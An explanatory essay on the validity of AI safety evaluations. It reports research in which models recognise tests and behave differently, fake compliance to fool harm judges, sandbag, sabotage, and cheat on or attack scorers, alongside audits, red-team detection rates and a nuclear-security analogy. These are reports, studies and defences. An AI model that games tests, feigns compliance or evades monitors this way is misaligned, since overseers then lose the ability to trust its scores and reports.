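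Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted. Other researchers look for mentions of testing in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in one set of tests. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that measured awareness of being tested had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues also cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported in Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model.

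Some figures from 2026 are much lower. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rate in its tests as extremely low. The tests differ, and some are easier to recognise, so these findings don't contradict the higher ones. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document from the same year, reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being under test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

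If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it does not recognise tests. Li and colleagues point out that models without a chain of thought mention testing less than 1 per cent of the time, though they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. Researchers also often use another language model to search the reasoning for mentions, so the counts depend on that model too.

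### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers. The researchers then repeated it, starting every prompt with a statement that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost every model shown. When models mentioned testing without having been told about it, their bias was only somewhat lower than when they didn't mention it.

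The difference may arise because models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make the two groups of unprompted replies more alike. Alternatively, the added sentence may work as an instruction to be careful, in which case the experiment exaggerates the effect of recognition. The wider evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

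The error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, as Li and colleagues note. In the second case, $h_t$ is larger than $h_u$ and the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator who finds signs that the model recognized the test therefore can't simply add a safety margin to the measured harm rate.

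### Making a test look like use

The simplest remedy is not to announce the test. An evaluator can also run the same requests with and without an announcement. A difference would show that the model's behaviour depends on what it is told about testing. If the model behaved the same way in both, it might still have recognised the unannounced test.

A more ambitious remedy is to build the test from real conversations. The evaluator removes the last reply from a recorded conversation and has the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original remain. Conversations first written with Claude models looked more like real use than those written with GPT or Gemini models, and the gap remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

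Evaluators can use such measurements to find and rewrite tests that models spot easily. But if they keep rewriting a test until the model classifies it as real use, they need to check the final version with questions that played no part in the rewriting. That check still assumes that the model answers honestly, an assumption Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report from November 2026 about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. A sealed environment prevents this, but the model may more easily recognise it as a test. Adjusting a model's internal activity, as Hua and colleagues did, avoids the need for a convincing setting but requires access to the model's internals. The adjustment may also change more than the model's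 response to being tested.

### Replies that only look harmful

In the bakery's first test, the judge counted invented recipes as leaks. A model can also invent an answer to withhold help. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that was useless in practice.

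Many models preferred pretending to refusing. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models pretended more often, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Across all the models compared, pretending was not reliably linked to general capability. The team also checked whether reasoning, one type of training or a general tendency to lie explained the differences, and found no significant effect. Because the prompt explained that pretending was an option and gave examples, these results don't show how often models pretend when nobody suggests it.

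In a second experiment, the team told models to write harmful-looking but deliberately flawed replies, removed the refusals, and gave the rest to eight widely used judges. All the judges mistook fakes for real successes, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Even StrongREJECT and HarmScore failed, although their designers built them to distinguish an accurate answer from mere compliance. The original Llama Guard did best, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to its tendency to miss real harm.

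Such fakes can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model answers 100 requests with 5 harmful replies, 30 fakes and 65 refusals, and another answers them with 15 harmful replies and 85 refusals. A judge that flags every harmful-looking reply would give the first an ASR of 35 per cent and the second 15 per cent, although the second is three times as likely to help an attacker. If the first model's developer trained it to refuse instead of faking, its ASR would fall to 5 per cent, but it would still give just as many harmful replies. The retrained model might even be less secure, because fakes can waste the time of an attacker who can't recognise them.

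Panfilov and colleagues had more success with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its replies. They told the model to answer wrongly and tested the probes on mathematics problems, where they could check every answer. In larger models, the probes reliably separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones, and they also classified the fake harmful replies as deceptive. An advantage of using mathematics is that the answers can be labelled right or wrong without asking another judge. Applying the probes to other subjects still assumes that deception produces similar internal activity there, and an outside evaluator may not have access to that activity.

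### When the model exploits the scoring

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

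| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

One set of attempts can give three different success rates, depending on how cheating is counted. If a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40 per cent when cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent when it counts as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) when the cheated tasks are excluded.

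Each rule suits a different claim. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the work as instructed, but it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get the scorer to accept its answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Under all three rules, any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

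METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on evidence from outside the disputed test, namely the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, though OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied those scores.

A tested model can even target the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were pursuing the judge's verdict, $J$, instead of the criterion, $s$, that the verdict was supposed to represent.

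In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. The inference is weaker for behaviour that a model conceals, since catching obvious cheating is weak evidence that a developer would catch hidden cheating. METR recognises this, and says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

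### Models that grade their developer's work

Developers also use their own models to produce the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Anthropic had its own models rate the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the ratings are based on internal records such as Slack messages and run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

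The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, so the 26 per cent figure depends heavily on how well the rater distinguishes AL3 from AL4. If it labelled one in five AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true share at AL4 would be about 10 per cent. The February figure would be evidence against such a high error rate if the same model rated both months and much of the work was already at AL3 in February.

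Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A direct check would be to have staff rate a random sample of the tasks they supervised without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the wider question from outside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

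One specific worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from itself or a related model. Measuring it takes more than one judge. If model A scores its own replies at 8 and model B's at 7, A's replies may simply be better. Let $S_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $i$ gives to model $j$. The combined self-preference of the two judges is

$$(S_{AA}-S_{AB})-(S_{BA}-S_{BB})$$

If B also scores A's replies at 8 and its own at 7, the result is $(8-7)-(8-7)=0$. The judges agree, so there is no sign of self-preference.

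Li and colleagues found that model family had only a small effect when six models rated one another's transcripts of real use. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more like a test, the average rating was 0.498 when both models came from the same family and 0.521 when they didn't. Transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the rest by 0.155, much more than this gap of 0.023. Because the models were judging whether a transcript came from a test, the 0.023 gap can't be used to correct verdicts about quality or harm. Research on preference leakage found that the choice of judge could change many verdicts on chat quality.

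Using a grader from another model family removes one reason for favouritism, but not the weaknesses that graders share. Panfilov and colleagues' judges came from several developers, and all accepted fakes. The problem is worse if the tested model also helps to write the requests or repair the scoring program. If the bakery's assistant cannot recognise a recipe written as proportions, it may never suggest asking for one, so a new grader would have no such reply to examine.

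### Reading the transcripts

People can catch some of these problems by reading what the model did instead of relying on its score. Reading helped METR distinguish cheating from honest success, but people can't always judge what they read. Panfilov and colleagues note that neither non-experts nor weaker models can verify a chemical recipe written by a leading model.

The volume of transcripts is another obstacle. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". Anthropic monitors its own agents on a larger scale. According to Mint, an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies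 a weekly total of 50 to 100 million.

Those 50 cases can show whether the system's most serious warnings are justified, but not how much it misses. To find that out, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share with faults would be about 1 per cent, provided the readers missed nothing. In 50 million transcripts, that would still allow for about 500,000 with faults.

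## Tests with known answers: planted faults and later outcomes

A transcript usually shows what a model did, but not always why. If the bakery's assistant tells a customer that it has no rye recipe, it may be trying to mislead her or it may have misread its instructions. To test a method for telling these apart, an evaluator needs cases where she already knows the answer. She can plant a fault in a system and see whether the test finds it, or compare the test's results with what later happens in use, though both are hard to do when the fault is deception.

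### When nobody can label the examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to validate a deception detector, namely ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They mean strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone else believe something false to achieve some outcome. A correct label therefore depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

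One obstacle is that behaviour can be misleading without being planned. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, but a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Researchers can't tell which from the summaries alone, so they would have to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changed.

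Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one prompt from MASK, a published honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security incident and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but wrote its answer like a scene in a novel, with the agent snapping to attention. MASK would label this dishonest, although a novelist isn't lying when she writes a character who lies. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were plausible, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were.

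A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. But after a MASK prompt, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. A researcher who labelled the Qwen answers as lies would count it as an error when a detector correctly treated them as honest.

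Researchers have proposed several ways around these obstacles. One is to look for any statement that contradicts what the model believes, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes. Another is to rely on the chain of thought, since a written plan to mislead someone provides a clear label. But a model that deceived without writing down a plan would be labelled honest, so a detector that only searched the reasoning for words such as "mislead" might get an excellent score.

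Another proposal is to train a false belief into a model, so that researchers know what it believes. They would still have to check that the training had worked, and if they had also trained the model to hide the belief, they couldn't check by asking it. Models working as agents provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words, but there are also more innocent explanations for what they do. Finally, Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody could demonstrate this without labelled examples of strategic lies, which are missing.

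They consider the problem difficult but not hopeless, and their argument still allows narrower claims. An evaluator can check whether a detector flags an agent that altered a test and then reported that its program passed, without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. The probes in the previous section support a similarly narrow claim, since a model that answers mathematics problems wrongly when told to may not be deceiving anyone.

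### Uncertain labels in research on human lies

Research on human lying shows how much the type of label can matter. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that classify people's written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. Only 36 reports used statements that researchers could verify, for example by asking participants to describe an object or a video. Another 110 had clear labels that researchers could not verify, typically because they told participants to lie or tell the truth but could not check what each person said. Another 75 inferred the labels from evidence such as court decisions or raters' impressions.

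Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent on equal numbers of true and deceptive statements, where guessing would give 50. They used a regression to predict accuracy from the type of label, adjusting for the data source, how the program represented the text, the type of classifier, the testing procedure and the balance of truths and lies. The regression also allowed for similarities between results from the same report or dataset. Predicted accuracy was 82.2 per cent with verifiable labels and 87.9 per cent with clear but unverifiable ones.

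This is an association between studies, so it does not prove that unverifiable labels inflate accuracy. Loconte and colleagues suggest that an experimenter's instructions may separate truth from lies more cleanly. By contrast, predicted accuracy was 5.2 points lower for labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as court decisions, than for verifiable labels. An evaluator with doubtful labels therefore can't correct a detector's score by subtracting a standard amount, because she may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

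### Measuring a red team's detection rate

A planted fault avoids much of this uncertainty because the person who planted it knows what it is. Franklin's calibration reply, which describes physicists testing their detectors with pulses of known energy, relies on the same principle.

Suppose the bakery asks a programmer to prepare ten versions of its assistant, each with one hidden way to extract the rye recipe. One version reveals the recipe to anyone who asks for proportions of flour, and another to anyone who writes in Danish. A red team attacks all ten without knowing what the programmer did and finds six of the faults, a detection rate of 60 per cent.

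Ten faults are too few to measure the rate precisely. Let $\hat d$ be the share found, $n$ the number planted and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. A standard formula for the interval is

$$\frac{\hat d + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For six faults found out of ten, the formula gives an interval of 31 to 83 per cent. Finding 60 out of 100 would narrow it to 50 to 69 per cent. In a similar real case, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. The same formula gives an interval of 40 to 89 per cent for that result.

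The bakery can also use the detection rate to estimate how many natural faults its red team has missed. If the team finds nine natural faults and usually detects 60 per cent of planted ones, the assistant probably has about 15 natural faults, of which six are still undiscovered. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the total could be from 11 to 29. This calculation assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

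The programmer should also include some versions without planted faults. Otherwise, a red team could get a perfect score by declaring every version faulty. He should alter the assistant itself, because pasting the real recipe into a finished reply would test only the judge. With an altered assistant, the red team has to think of an attack that triggers the fault, and the judge then has to recognise the leak.

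### Blind audits

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a language model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's researchers proposed such games to answer a question posed in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*: "Did our audit catch everything?" In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

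In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could also recognise sound models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three that performed normally. The rules required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password, which proved that it had been hiding an ability. The auditors knew that some models might be sandbagging, but not which ones or how the red team had trained them.

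With 160 person-hours available, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three sound models. The red team had given these models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The auditors did better in an earlier practice game, where the red team made little effort, but they still missed one sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues note that one team of auditors and ten models, across both games, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

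Anthropic's own audit did much better against faults that nobody had tried to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results without knowing which models were saboteurs and identified all five correctly within two hours. If each model were equally likely to be a saboteur or benign, guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time.

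The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. However, the audit covered only saboteurs that made no special effort to escape detection, and finding all three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 44 per cent for faults of this kind.

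### One set of faults, planted in several ways

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't search for a fault again once they know what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, to run many more trials. They planted 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned a behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two further methods. There was one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training, making 56 in total.

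The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every investigation. A language model checked whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with its best tool.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The overall rate would be about 48 per cent if nine in ten test models came from the easiest group, and about 25 per cent if nine in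 ten came from the hardest.

Every model contained a planted behaviour, so these rates also don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model. The original model had quirks of its own, and the agent would get no credit for finding a real problem that nobody had planted.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Collins's objection to calibration applies to these audits too. An evaluator who relies on planted faults defines a fault as whatever her colleagues know how to plant. A red team might learn to find those faults but miss the ones that arise during ordinary training.

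*AuditBench* provides some support for this objection. The agent's best tool, which made models continue plain text, succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models. These models had learned their behaviours from documents, so the tool may have worked partly by recovering traces of those documents. A fault that developed in another way would leave no such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow training changes only a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find.

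Natural faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. The researchers think a model that arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning might reveal its plan in its chain of thought, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to expose it.

The bakery could depend less on one programmer's imagination by asking several people to plant faults independently. If the red team found nine of the programmer's ten faults but only two of a novelist's ten, reporting the rates separately, rather than as an average of 55 per cent, would show which attacks the team tends to overlook. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly recommend testing audit methods on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of those models best resemble future systems.

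The bakery can also reuse faults that people discover after release. It can put an old leak back into the assistant and ask a red team that has never heard of it to look for problems. Because the leak arose naturally, nobody chose it for being easy or hard to plant. A collection of these leaks would still leave out any that nobody has noticed. It would also need regular additions, because once a leak is public, the next red team may know about it.

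Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent also found some natural behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a tendency in Claude models to drift towards spiritual themes. This is evidence that the agent can find more than planted faults, but its detection rate for natural faults cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many there were.

### Comparing a forecast with later use

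An evaluator who waits for results from real use doesn't have to guess what natural faults look like. Before the bakery releases its new assistant, for instance, she could forecast how often it will leak recipes, then compare her forecast with the actual rate. Psychologists call a test score's ability to predict a later outcome predictive validity.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that replays earlier user conversations through a new model and measures how often its replies show various kinds of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested the method on four GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at data from its actual use.

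*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that, in the GPT-5.4 study, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92 per cent of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from challenging prompts was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This is direct evidence that a score on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to whether a problem will become more or less common in use.

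Difficult prompts are still useful for showing how a model behaves in severe situations that ordinary users seldom create. Predicting the direction of change is easier than predicting its size. If a developer predicts that a problem will become twice as common and it becomes ten times as common, the direction is right but the developer has seriously underestimated the problem.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers used the same measurement before and after release. A judge that misclassifies invented recipes as leaks would do so both times, so close agreement between the two figures would not show that its verdicts were correct.

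Most outside evaluators can't read a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five of its models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and a judge based on GPT-5 Thinking scored the replies in 19 categories. The researchers compared the results with estimates from about 200,000 or more real conversations per model. Outside evaluators could produce the WildChat forecasts themselves, but to check them they would still need the company to reveal how often the problems occurred in use.

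### Bug bounties and incidents

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report faults. Because participants choose their own attacks, it provides evidence beyond what the developer's red team produced. If someone sends the bakery its real recipe and the conversation that revealed it, the bakery can confirm the leak without using the judge.

Comparing the bounty reports with the red team's findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults neither group found. Suppose the red team found 12 faults, bounty hunters found 10, and 4 faults were on both lists. The red team had found 4 of the hunters' 10, so its detection rate was about 40 per cent. If its 12 faults are 40 per cent of the total, there are

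$$N = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

faults altogether. The two groups have found 18 different ones, which leaves 12.

The estimate assumes that each group is as likely to find the faults the other missed as the faults the other found. In practice, both groups will tend to find the obvious faults. Suppose there are 30 faults. Both groups always find the 10 most obvious, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the other 20. On average, each group would find 12 faults and they would share 10.2, which gives an estimate of about 14. The bakery would think it had found nearly all the faults when more than half remained.

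A lack of bounty reports is weak evidence of safety unless the bakery knows how many people looked and how hard they tried. A small reward may attract only people who try a few familiar tricks. The bakery could also test the bounty by planting a harmless fault in the assistant and seeing how long it takes someone to report it.

Incidents after release are evidence about real attackers and users. But the number recorded depends on how many people use the system and how many incidents people notice and report. If the bakery learns of two leaks in a month with 1,000 customers and four in a month with 10,000, the number has doubled but the rate per customer has fallen by 80 per cent. Even that rate may be wrong if the bakery only discovers leaks when a rival sells a similar loaf.

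Incidents after release are better evidence of what a test missed than of whether its warnings were justified. A responsible developer repairs the faults that a red team finds, so those faults should cause no incidents. Critics might then say that the red team exaggerated the danger, even though its warning prevented the harm. To check a warning, the developer can reproduce the fault in a sealed copy of the original system.

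### Rare harms and models that keep changing

Measuring rare problems takes a lot of data. OpenAI calculates that a problem found in about 0.003 per cent of conversations has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. One appearance proves that the problem exists, but it doesn't show whether the problem is less common in a new model, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

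Suppose the old model has this problem in 0.003 per cent of conversations and the new one in half as many. In 100,000 conversations with each, the developer would expect three cases from the old model and one or two from the new one, but the new model could easily show more cases by chance. She would need about 1.5 million conversations with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large AI company can collect that many quickly, though someone or something still has to judge them. A bakery with 100 customer conversations a day would take 41 years to collect that many.

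Systems rarely stay the same long enough to collect a large sample of later outcomes. The developer may change the model, its instructions or its filters every few weeks, while customers find new uses for it and attackers find new methods. Combining data from several versions gives a larger sample, but it can hide a problem that only one version had. Keeping old versions lets the developer replay the same conversations later, but a replay can't show how customers would have responded to the new replies.

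Waiting for real attacks is not an acceptable way to test for the most severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators can instead plant a harmless secret in the model in place of the dangerous information, then measure how often the test finds it. That detection rate applies to the real danger only if the secret is about as hard to extract as the dangerous information, and evaluators need separate evidence for that.

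## Who defines, runs and reports the test

Guards at nuclear power plants have to be tested before a real attack happens. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, does this with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. A team of attackers tries to reach and damage the equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel, and the guards try to stop them. In 2004, the company that guarded about half of the country's plants won the contract to supply the attackers.

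### A guard company that tested its own guards

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the nuclear industry came to recruit the mock attackers who test its plants. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the industry had supplied attackers for each exercise, usually police officers or guards from that plant or another. Later trials showed that these teams did not always fight like trained adversaries. NRC staff thought the agency would need to hire 40 people to form its own team and would miss its deadline. In December 2003 the commissioners decided to let the industry recruit a permanent team to NRC standards.

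The industry would have preferred each plant to keep its own team. Its representatives feared that a permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers in the design basis threat, the NRC's threat model for what a plant must be able to repel. The fear was partly fair, because a plant should not fail for losing to attackers stronger than those it is required to stop. But the plants' owners also had an interest in facing attackers who did not improve.

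In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, chose the Wackenhut Corporation from two bidders to supply the mock attackers for security exercises at nuclear plants. A watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), objected that Wackenhut guarded 30 of the country's 64 plants, so its attackers would face its own guards there. POGO thought no amount of NRC oversight would make the results credible. A manager inside the NRC also wondered whether Wackenhut would attack its competitors' sites harder than its own. In *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, Wells (2004) of Congress's audit office testified that the arrangement could compromise the exercises.

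In its reply to POGO, the NRC (2004) stressed that it designed, ran and evaluated the exercises itself. NRC inspectors chose the targets, approved the attackers' plans and decided the result, while NRC contractors followed the attackers throughout. The industry had also promised three safeguards:

- The attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, instead of to the head of its nuclear guard business.
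- Wackenhut would recruit attackers from all nuclear sites, including those that its competitors guarded.
- No attacker would take part in an exercise at his or her home site.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered these steps reasonable, but found that they were voluntary and that the NRC could not enforce them. The Nuclear Energy Institute could check two of the promises against team lists, but had to rely on the chief executive's word about the reporting line. Nobody could guarantee that the two sides of Wackenhut never exchanged plans. The NRC had also sent out its schedule of exercises much earlier than necessary, and an industry employee may have passed on the date of one. In March 2006, the manager responsible for keeping the attackers separate from the guards moved to another job at Wackenhut.

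The investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. They thought the NRC's inspectors would probably detect it, partly because the inspectors knew in advance how long a guard should take to reach each post after an alarm. A guard who arrived much too early might have known the attack plan. That check works less well against an attacker who holds back slightly, and an NRC official admitted that nobody could observe everything. But one commissioner pointed out that the old system had a worse conflict of interest, because some plants had used their own guards as the attackers.

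### A result that was too good

A compromised test at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, came to light because its results contradicted an outside prediction. On 26 June 2003, the plant's guards defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

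The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the plant. Its Office of Inspector General reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards had viewed the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The guards denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. The guards worked for Wackenhut Services, a subsidiary of Wackenhut, which had also helped to plan the tests in detail.

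The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, when other contractors had run the guard force. Some said guards had put the batteries in their laser equipment backwards, or smeared mud on its sensors, so it would not register a hit. The inspectors found the testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. The two employees whom witnesses named denied the leaks.

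Y-12 used live exercises to check its simulations, so four honest wins might have shown that the simulations underestimated the guards. Because two guards had seen the plans, the wins could not support that conclusion. But without the simulations, the manager would have seen only a perfect score, with no prediction to compare it with. An AI developer could get a similar warning by asking someone outside the test team to forecast the result.

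Outside testers alone did not solve the problem. After a break-in at Y-12 in 2012, DOE headquarters sent its own team to test the guards. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New* reports that a federal inspector found the written test and its answers in a guard vehicle. According to AP's *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the questions had circulated widely among the guards, and the inspector general warned that similar leaks elsewhere might have gone undiscovered.

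### Developers that set their own thresholds

Even when Wackenhut supplied the attackers, the NRC defined the threat and decided who had won. AI developers usually define the threat and judge the results themselves, and they also choose the tests and decide whether to release the model. Anthropic, for example, sets its own danger thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and assesses its models in Risk Reports.

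METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Transluce, another non-profit, is reviewing OpenAI's evaluations of deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of that review. The table compares these two reviews with the nuclear exercises.

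| Role | Nuclear exercises from November 2004 | Anthropic's Risk Report | OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the criterion | NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Makes the attacks or tests | Wackenhut's team, with targets and plans subject to NRC control | Anthropic | OpenAI, with some additions by Transluce |
| Judges the results | NRC inspectors | Anthropic, with a review by METR | OpenAI, with a review by Transluce |
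| Sees the raw data | NRC inspectors and contractors | Anthropic, with selected unpublished material for METR | OpenAI, with many transcripts for Transluce |
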